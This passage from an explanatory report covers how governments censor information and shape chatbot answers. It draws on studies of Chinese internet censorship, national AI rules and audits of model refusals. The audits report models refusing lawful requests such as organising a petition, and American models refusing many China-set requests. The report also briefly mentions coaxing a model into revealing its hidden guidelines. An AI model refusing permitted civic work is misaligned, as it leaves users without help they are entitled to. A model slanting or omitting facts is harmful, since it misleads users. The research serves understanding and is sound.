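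Free access alone also did very little. Only 55% of students offered just the VPN activated it, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Regular VPN users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news sites that China blocked, and that share did not grow over the months.

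The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students got newsletters that described foreign news outlets and explained how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. The newsletters had no visible effect on what students read. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the VPN now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

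The students kept reading after the quizzes stopped in March 2016, and were still reading when the study ended in April 2017. Over that year, students who got both the VPN and the encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than students who got only the VPN, counting those who never activated it as zero. That is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged on its website. The students also read much more when Chinese media left out important news. In the week when newspapers published the Panama Papers, a large leak of documents about offshore companies, their reading time was 157% above its average. When the free VPN ran out, 23% of them paid to keep it.

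Reading foreign news changed what the students knew and thought. On seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not covered, they got an average of 0.9 more right than other students. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, about 0.9 percentage points less than other students expected. Everyone could earn a bonus for an accurate guess. The students also became too optimistic about American growth, so not all their beliefs became more accurate.

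Among the other students, 21% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 34.5% of those who had read foreign news. Those who had read it were no more likely to say they had joined a protest. A government worried about its survival is presumably much less alarmed by losing some talented graduates than by having them protest.

Chen and Yang calculate a persuasion rate for each outcome, and the median is about 45%. The rate for Fox News is far lower, at 12%, but the comparison is rough because that figure is based on votes and theirs mostly on survey answers. Students who had thought well of the government before the experiment changed more than those who had not, whereas Nazi radio and Russian television mostly moved people who already agreed with them. One possible reason is that the students were learning about events they had never heard of, so they had less basis for disputing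 what they learned. Another is that students who were already critical had less room to move on the survey's scales. Chen and Yang advise caution about these comparisons between groups.

### Why they had not looked before

More than 99% of the students knew that China censored the internet, and fear does not seem to have held them back. Chen and Yang told students that the VPN service logged their activity, and 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to look at pornography at least once. A payment of $2.50 also got many of them to open a banned newspaper.

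Chen and Yang think an important reason was that students underestimated what they were missing. Before the experiment, students who already paid for a VPN rated foreign news as a more valuable addition to Chinese reports than other students did. The encouraged students came to agree after reading some foreign news. Habit may also explain why they kept reading, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. But it is hard to judge the value of news one has never seen, so a censor who hides information also reduces demand for it. The firewall also keeps demand low because a newspaper that few people in China can open has little reason to advertise there.

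Word of mouth did not make up for this. A student who knew about a censored event had about a 12% chance of informing a roommate without access. Someone who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, so the person who knows has to bring it up, which may feel risky. Students who had read the news also tended to assume, wrongly, that everyone else knew it.

Chen and Yang used these results to simulate how many students would know about the Panama Papers if all students received the same treatment. Their figures imply that about 65% would know with no change. Giving everyone free access would add only 3 percentage points. Access and encouragement together would raise the share to 98%, and it would stay above 90% after students had to pay for access themselves.

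Unblocking the internet would therefore close 3 points of a 33-point gap. Encouragement without access would have closed almost none of it, since the students could not have opened the newspaper. Low demand and blocked access together protect the government. In an article by the American Economic Association, Yang advises opponents of censorship that "we need to tell people where to look". The simulation leaves out the government's response, and Chen and Yang expect that giving everyone access would provoke a crackdown. They also warn that results from elite students may not hold for other people.

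An uncontrolled chatbot would have the same problem as the free VPN, because people would mostly ask it about things other than censored events. They might still learn more from it than from a VPN, since its answer to a related question can mention a censored event. A controlled chatbot's answer would omit the event, and the user would have no reason to suspect there was more to ask.

### What censors removed and what they left up

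The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites. Censors at Chinese internet companies also delete what people in China write to each other, and their choices show what the government is most worried about. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before censors could delete them. They later checked the same pages to see which posts had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13%, usually within a day.

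King and colleagues proposed that censors target collective-action potential, removing posts about any event that could bring people together outside the government's control, even if the posts praise the government. If censors instead wanted to make the government look good, they should have removed critical posts more often than friendly ones.

To compare the two theories, King and colleagues found 87 surges of posts on a topic and identified the event behind each. They counted an event as having collective-action potential if it involved a protest or crowd, someone who had organised one before, or a kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past. In surges about such events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. In surges about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than at other times.

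Whether a post supported or attacked the government made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of posts on both sides about the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou. On the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they removed about 10% on both sides. They left up a post that accused a city government of greed and said its officials all had mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's housing policy. They also removed posts spreading a false, non-political rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had set off a rush to the shops.

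There were two exceptions. Censors consistently removed pornography, and they removed criticism of themselves.

Many Chinese sites review posts before publishing them, and the first study could not examine posts blocked at that stage. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly assigning which kind of post each account would send. Posts about protests or similar events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about government policy. Criticising the government again made no difference, even when a post named individual leaders.

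Criticism can help the central government by showing which local officials are corrupt or incompetent before people are angry enough to protest. It also does less to help people organise than news of a crowd outside the mayor's office, which shows that others are willing to act. Chinese language models seem to make a similar distinction between criticism and news of collective action in what they refuse, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

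These studies do not show that Chinese people could safely write whatever they liked as long as they did not organise. King and colleagues could not observe what people were too frightened to write, and they did not study arrests. The posts they analysed date from 2011 and 2013, and they acknowledge in later work that the rules keep changing.

Their later work is about flooding. People had long suspected Chinese officials of paying people to post as ordinary citizens, and most journalists and academics assumed these posters argued with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, analysed emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of nearly half a million people in southern China. They found 43,757 such posts and estimate that the government produces about 448 million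 a year nationwide.

Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. Most cheered for China or celebrated the Communist Party's revolutionary history, and the writers coordinated what they posted and when. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to change the subject, especially when people might otherwise discuss a protest. Internet users did not seem to recognise the tactic. When they accused someone of posting for the government, the post was usually argumentative or taunted foreign countries. Only 5% of the posts that drew these accusations were cheerleading. People were looking for propaganda that tried to persuade them, so they probably overlooked most of the government's actual posts.

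The national total is extrapolated from one district, and counting posts doesn't show how many readers they distracted. But a state could easily build this method into a chatbot, which could answer a question about a protest with several paragraphs about the city's new railway.

### When censorship backfired

Friction works less well when it suddenly takes away something people use every day. The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts studied the results in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). Lantern, an online collection of research findings on censorship, reports that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th place among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. About 53% of active Instagram users, between 8 and 16 million people, found a way to keep using it.

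People who used a VPN to reach Instagram could also reach other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day Instagram was blocked. About 80% of the first accounts these new users followed were about entertainment or sport, but Lantern also reports that within two days they were discussing Hong Kong at about the same rate as established Chinese users. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People who wanted their photographs back, and had no particular wish to defy the government, also came across political content.

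The Beijing students also had a VPN and used Twitter, but most of them took no interest in foreign news. Timing may explain much of the difference. The Instagram users joined Twitter during a political crisis that was widely discussed there, while the students got their VPN in an ordinary December. The measures also differ, since Chen and Yang could see that students visited Twitter but not what they read there.

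The block still worked on nearly half of Instagram's active users, who did not get around it even though they had lost something they enjoyed. A government can also avoid evasion by blocking a service early. Facebook was already blocked, and Chinese users had a close substitute in the domestic site RenRen. Similarly, blocking a foreign chatbot before people come to rely on it would probably provoke much less evasion than taking it away once they use it for work every day.

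A crisis can lead more people to seek out censored information even when the government blocks nothing new. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found that more people got around the firewall during the pandemic. They came for news about the virus but also saw unrelated, politically sensitive information. Roberts calls crises and sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel" of friction, according to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. A government that relies on friction is therefore most likely to lose control of information during a crisis, when it most needs that control.

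Noticing censorship can also lead people to seek out the censored source. When some of the Beijing students realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of Chinese leaders, they spent significantly more time reading it.

Most East Germans could compare their own news with West German television. When large numbers of people were leaving the country in 1989, East German state television misreported the crisis. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) combines weekly surveys of East Germans' opinions of state television with daily records of West German news broadcasts. Viewers disapproved of the censorship when they could see from West German reports that their own news was false. Gläßel and Paula argue that this added to the outrage in the weeks before the revolution.

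Yet the same foreign television seems to have helped the regime in calmer times. Kern and Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who watched it became more supportive of their government. Chen and Yang mention this result as an exception to the usual effect of outside media. The paper's title suggests that good entertainment made life under the regime easier to bear.

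The two findings are compatible if the effect of a foreign source depends on how people use it. For years, East Germans watched West German television as pleasant evening entertainment, but in the autumn of 1989 they could use it to check specific claims about an event they cared about. Letting in foreign media can therefore benefit a regime until the regime wants to lie about something important.

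The emigration crisis was also unusually hard to hide because it touched ordinary life, and many viewers must have known a colleague or neighbour who had left. Gläßel and Paula measured the effect of conflicting news reports, so their study does not show how much people learned from what they saw for themselves. But personal experience should expose a false report in much the same way, and a firewall cannot block it. A student in Beijing would not have learned about the Panama Papers from daily life. A state could use a chatbot to deny that the papers existed without most users noticing, but if it used one to claim that a closed factory was still open, everyone who had worked there would know the claim was false.

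## How can a government control what a language model says?

The Chinese censors that King and colleagues studied mostly deleted posts after people had written them. With a language model, a government can intervene before the model produces any text. The government has five main points of control, which differ widely in how easily users can notice them. They also differ in whether they still work on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify.

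| Point of control | What a user notices | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the pretraining text | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Post-training on approved answers | Refusals, but not slant | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| Hidden operator instructions | Nothing, unless the text leaks | No |
| Filters on questions and answers | Often an error message or a vanishing answer | No |
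| Blocking foreign services | The site does not load | No |

### Selecting the pretraining text

China has the most detailed public rules on training text. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires developers to inspect a random sample before they collect text from a source. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, they may not use the source. They must check again after collecting the text, then filter what is left with keyword lists, automatic classifiers and spot checks. The standard lists 29 kinds of forbidden information, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, but also pornography, age discrimination and breach of copyright.

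A source can be an entire web domain, so if a foreign newspaper's China coverage pushed it past the 5% threshold, its science and football pages would be excluded too.

Users can hardly detect that material was removed from a model's training data, because a model trained without any text about an event looks like any other model that lacks information. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, call it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable material from datasets this large. A model can also make up a forbidden statement that was not in its training data.

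China's older censorship also helps control what language models say. Decades of deletion have left little about protests in the Chinese-language text that developers collect, according to Pan and Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Text in other languages could fill the gap, and the standard allows it if developers combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but it gives no ratio.

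### Post-training on approved answers

Post-training gives a government more precise control, because the developer can show the model what to say on a given subject. The Chinese standard suggests that companies keep a bank of risky test questions, train the model on it and test again after every update. They can also train the model on answers that staff have labelled for safety, and at least one auditor must approve each of these answers. At least 90% of the model's own answers must be free of the listed risks.

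The standard applies this pass rate to the model's direct output, before any other processing. Under that wording, a company cannot pass by adding a strict filter to a model that would otherwise fail. It has to change the model itself, and if it then publishes that model's weights, they will contain the same control.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights when researchers ran the model on their own machines. In *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, a much smaller comparison from early 2024, Yu put the same questions to models on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, and on the companies' Chinese platforms. The results were mixed. Alibaba's Qianwen called mocking political leaders without punishment a fundamental human right on Hugging Face,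 but on the Chinese platform it answered that this depended on the type of regime. DeepSeek took the government's side in both places. It seems that some companies were then relying mainly on controls outside the model, while others had trained the government's position into the model itself.

The standard also gives developers a reason to slant a model's answers, which is harder to notice than an open refusal. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Companies must keep at least 500 questions that the model may not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. According to CEIAS, a model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the harmless questions. Developers therefore cannot safely have a model refuse to discuss the political system, and have to train it to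 give acceptable answers.

### Hidden operator instructions

Hidden instructions from the operator take minutes to write and need no retraining, so a government can use them to respond to a scandal the day it breaks. But another company that runs the same weights can write different instructions or none.

Outsiders often cannot tell such an instruction from a trained habit. CEIAS reports that the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, got Alibaba's Qwen3 to reveal guidelines it followed for questions about China, such as to focus on the country's achievements. For questions about Kenya or Belgium, the guideline was to be neutral and objective. A model can apparently learn in training to behave as if it had been given an instruction. In CEIAS's own tests, behavior that seems trained may instead come from instructions. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes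 questions on to various hosting companies, and those companies may have added instructions of their own.

### Filters that delete an answer on the screen

Training only changes how likely a model is to say something, but the law holds Chinese companies responsible for every answer, so their services also use filters. Ablove and colleagues presented the first study of these filters at a security conference in February 2026.

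The researchers tested five services in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship, and asked each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times per service. A program typed the questions into the ordinary web page as a person would. The researchers recorded and decrypted all the traffic between the page and the company's server, so they could compare what the server sent with what the user saw.

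Ablove and colleagues found that the services can block a conversation at three stages:

1. When the question arrives, a filter can reject it before the model starts work. Except at Baidu-Chat, a question stopped at this stage was stopped all five times. Four of the services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" this way in both forms of Chinese.
2. If the chatbot searches the web first, Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi can stop after the results come in. The links have by then already reached the user's computer, though the page may not show them.
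3. While the model is answering, a filter reads the text as it appears. If it finds something forbidden, the service halts and replaces the answer with an error message.

Because of the third stage, a user can watch an answer disappear, as Pan did when she asked DeepSeek about the Great Wall. A model produces its answer a few characters at a time, and services send each piece immediately so that people don't have to wait. The filter may detect a problem only near the end. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the deleted answers were on average almost as long as complete ones. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a full, neutral reply naming Xi Jinping, but the user was left with a warning that the "output text data may contain inappropriate content".

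Blocking during the answer is also inconsistent. Of the 349 questions that one service blocked at least once while answering, it blocked only 29 on all five attempts. This is because the filter reacts to the wording, which changes each time the model answers. The service blocks a question far more reliably if the answers nearly always include Xi's name than if they include it only occasionally.

Some of the blocking is hard to recognise. When DeepSeek rejects a question, its message looks like an ordinary refusal by the model, and the researchers needed the recorded traffic to tell the two apart. Baidu-Chat sometimes received a complete answer but displayed only a word or two, which a user could easily mistake for a fault in the page. Censorship is much easier to notice when an answer already on the screen is deleted. This probably happens because companies want to show answers quickly, since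 a company that wanted to hide its censorship would check the whole answer before showing any of it.

The services differed widely. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Doubao may not be the freest, because the study did not count refusals and slanted answers that came from the model itself, and a model trained to avoid banned content leaves less for a filter to block. Ablove and colleagues tested from outside mainland China, so users inside it may have seen something different, though the pattern of blocking was the same from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

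These filters run on the company's servers, and the downloadable versions of the models do not have them. However, the standard requires phones with a built-in model to include a module that checks answers against a keyword list, keeps logs and downloads new keywords when the phone is online. A state can thus require a filter on a device even if it cannot keep one attached to a downloadable model.

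Besides making information harder to find, the same software can make people somewhat afraid to look for it. Services must warn users that they will be suspended if they repeatedly enter forbidden material. Companies must also report users who do something illegal with the chatbot. Many Chinese services ask for a mainland phone number, which is tied to an identity card, so users' questions are not anonymous.

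### Blocking foreign services

These controls would achieve little if users could use ChatGPT instead. China began blocking it in February 2023, according to Pan and Xu, about three months after its launch and before most people could have come to depend on it. China also blocks Hugging Face, though Yu notes that Chinese laboratories still publish their models there to attract attention abroad.

Anyone who tries to visit a blocked site can tell that it is blocked, but many people never try. Blocking the site does not affect a foreign model that people in the country have already downloaded.

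### How China makes companies do the work

The Chinese government controls what language models say much as it controls social media, by making companies responsible for what appears on their services and punishing those that fail to control it. The main rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023.

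Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The Measures define none of these terms, so a company has to guess what they cover. It has reason to ban too much, since it can be penalized for banning too little. The gap between Baidu-Chat and Doubao suggests that companies interpret the terms very differently, or at least enforce their interpretations by different means.

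The Measures also say what a company must do when it discovers illegal content: stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities (Article 14). Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from and how staff labelled it (Article 19). Article 20 provides for technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Penalties range from warnings and orders to correct the fault to suspension of the service and criminal prosecution (Article 21). The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory may build an uncensored model for its own research.

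Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The second phrase closely resembles the collective-action potential that King and colleagues found led to the deletion of posts. In practice, the company registers the algorithm with the national regulator and the service with the regulator's provincial office, according to the law firm chapter by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

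To prepare, the company follows the 2025 standard, which supports the registration process. It must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and update them monthly. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Each of the eight risks grouped under socialist values, which range from subversion to pornography, requires at least 50 questions and 200 keywords.

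These numbers are less strict than they look. If a company tested its model on 2,000 questions and only the minimum of 400 fell under socialist values, the model could get half of those wrong and still score 90% overall, if it made no other mistakes. The regulator seems to have anticipated this, since Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that the regulator's specialist teams focused heavily on politically sensitive questions when they audited models.

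Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped to write the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow all of it.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also puts pressure on companies through campaigns. During one from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". These are the regulator's own claims, but they show that it asks for changes to both training data and filters. After another campaign in 2026, the companies behind four of the best-known chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot,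 tightened their review of training and output, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, lists the targets as false information, impersonation, vulgar material and harm to minors, and does not mention political criticism.

AI services have multiplied under registration. The regulator had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on registered services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also recorded 955 applications that run on someone else's registered model, so the state can influence all of these applications through a smaller number of developers. Each product must display the name of its model and a registration number, so a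 bad answer is easy to trace to the company behind it.

It is harder to show how much the law itself changed the answers. In Pan and Xu's tests, the Chinese model that predated the Measures refused far fewer political questions than the later Chinese models. But there was only one such model, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish cause.

Some Chinese rules have little to do with politics. The rules for companion chatbots that the government introduced in July 2026 require reminders after two hours of continuous use and intervention when a user is in severe distress. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) notes that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently suspended their AI agent features. The rules govern how people use a product and can affect whether it stays available, but they don't regulate what it says about history.

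### Russia's offer to developers

Russia favors models that comply with its rules but has so far not banned the others. A draft published in March 2026 would have let the authorities restrict or ban foreign tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to CADE's *Russia proposes powers to restrict or ban foreign AI tools*. By June the government had dropped the general ban, according to Кодачигов's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) in the newspaper *Izvestia*. Foreign systems already used in sensitive fields could stay until 2032 if their data remained in Russia. The government kept the power to specify cases in which only approved Russian models may be used, according to Interfax's *Правительство определит случаи обязательного применения только российских моделей ИИ* (2026).

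*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the law that took effect on 1 September. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged statuses, "sovereign" and "national". A developer that qualifies can get state support and perhaps a protected market. To qualify, it must be a Russian company and generate and store its model's answers in Russian-owned data centres. The model must also pass an assessment for conformity with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

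That last condition concerns content, but nobody yet knows how it will work. A presidential decree already lists the values, and the plan is to turn them into test questions. The digital ministry and the FSB, the security service, are drafting the procedure. Under the draft, developers would disclose their filters, and accredited laboratories would test the answers and try to get around the safeguards. As of early October, the government had not adopted the draft.

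Russia would also be judging models that were only partly made in Russia. Yandex used the weights of a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, in YandexGPT 5 Pro, and T-Bank and MTS also use Qwen weights in their models. The effects of Alibaba's post-training may remain in these models unless the Russian companies trained those effects out.

### American rules on content and on availability

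The main American federal measure on political content in language models applies to the models that the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour, so its idea of neutrality is open to political dispute. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as the model's hidden instructions. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the requirements into contracts.

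The order does not specify test questions or a pass rate, and it does not apply to chatbots that companies offer to the public. It could still affect those chatbots indirectly, since a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model than to maintain a separate version for the government.

The 2026 measures concern the availability of models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to its text, the order creates no licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's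 request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

A government that can withdraw a model gains power over what the model says once release depends on the model's answers, as it does in China through registration. The published American rules set no such condition. It is harder to know what officials ask for in private, and *The Information* reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

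The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's model, Claude. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

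Neither designation set rules for Claude's political answers, but a government that can punish a developer over one disagreement has some leverage in later disagreements. The California ruling suggests that American courts may limit how the government uses that leverage. A Chinese company that objected to Article 4 would have much less reason to expect help from a judge.

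## What do audits of models from different countries find?

China, Russia and the United States all have rules about what at least some language models may say. Rules alone don't show how a finished model behaves, so researchers audit models by asking those from different countries the same questions and comparing the answers. Much of this work concerns China, which has detailed rules and is one of the few countries besides the United States whose companies can build large general-purpose models.

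### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu put together 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked that whole edition in 2015. They tested four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025 and the other seven from 2023. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations.

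When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals were excluded.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for instance if it did not say that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at around 8%, did no worse than the GPT models.

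Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. When they asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main point. One described internet censorship as managing the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall. In a fabrication, the model makes something up, as when one stated that Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

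Fabrication is probably the most misleading, because the user gets no hint that the subject is sensitive. It is also the hardest to attribute to censorship, because models invent facts about people who rarely appear in their training text, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. But censorship can cause that scarcity. If censors have deleted most of what people in China wrote about Liu, a model could invent a biography for him even if its developer never considered him.

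Chinese models might also differ from American ones for reasons other than government pressure on the companies, such as having learned from different text. Pan and Xu reasoned that if training text explained the difference, the language of the question should matter a great deal. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The test isn't conclusive, because what a model learned from Chinese text may also affect its English answers.

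The Chinese models refused much less often on the 30 of 145 questions that covered less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and top leaders, and the gap with the American models narrowed. Pan and Xu had checked that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu returned information about these subjects. Chinese developers may also have had less computing power, or customers who wanted different things, but their models should then do worse on harmless subjects too. Weak engineering could explain the results only if it mainly affected questions about dissidents and protests, which is hard to believe.

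Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. They compared existing models at single points in time, and Chinese developers differ from American ones in many ways, any of which may explain part of the gap. They also questioned the models through an API, which lets a program use a model directly. The filters that Ablove and colleagues found run on the companies' own chat services, so their users may run into more censorship than Pan and Xu measured.

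### The same request in Beijing and in Washington

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

The requests, all lawful and nonviolent, came from an imaginary ordinary citizen who either supported or opposed the government. They covered 18 subjects, from the minimum wage to voter identification. Half were for help organising other people, for instance for a petition or a strike, and half were for help researching and writing something alone. Liu and colleagues set each request in Chinese cities, in the cities of a foreign democracy and in invented towns, changing only the names of the places and of the government.

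| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused requests about China far more often than similar requests about other places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics alone would not explain this difference, since a cautious model should refuse to help with a petition in Beijing about as often as with the same petition in Washington. The models also treated invented towns much like foreign cities, so they were not just reacting to place names.

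The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests for help with solitary work. This difference of 27 percentage points was larger than the 15 points added by opposing the government. The models refused even government supporters 54% of the time when they wanted to organise people, compared with 24% when they only wanted to write something. Organising added only 8 points for non-political activities such as a charity book drive, so organising as such was not the main trigger.

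This is close to what King and colleagues found on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts about crowds and protests whichever side they took. But those censors left up most criticism of government policy, while the models refused 42% of requests that opposed the government without organising anybody. That figure averages over all three settings, so the rate for China alone was presumably higher. The comparison is rough because a request to a chatbot differs from a post on a website, but it suggests that the models restrict speech more broadly than the censors did.

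The models could evidently tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. The models may refuse so broadly because developers are cautious when rules are vague, because training models to refuse harmful requests in general has side effects, or because the training text includes state media. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

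A plain comparison of Chinese and American models gave a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues tested the models on 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. With only eight models, this difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of these divisions produced a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made the difference disappear.

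The harmful political requests were also a poor test of censorship. They were for help with acts such as rigging elections, censoring the press and staging a coup, which developers in any country might want a model to refuse. A high score on "political refusals" could therefore come from a model that refuses to help a would-be dictator or from one that refuses to help a petitioner.

Like Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused what they found. Changing the city in a request shows that a model treats China differently, but not why. This caution is justified because the American models refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, though Chinese rules for public chatbots do not apply to services that operate only abroad. They also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for help with solitary work, by about 14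 percentage points. A model might learn from ordinary news reports that protest in China is dangerous, and become less likely to help with it.

### American models and other countries' laws

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that American models give cautious answers about other countries too. The board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews what Meta allows on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it tested ten commercial models, eight of them American (including one of Meta's) and two from DeepSeek.

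The board chose five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no laws against it or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Writing in English from an Australian internet address, it asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the countries' leaders and institutions. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which again suggests extra caution about content that could bring people together.

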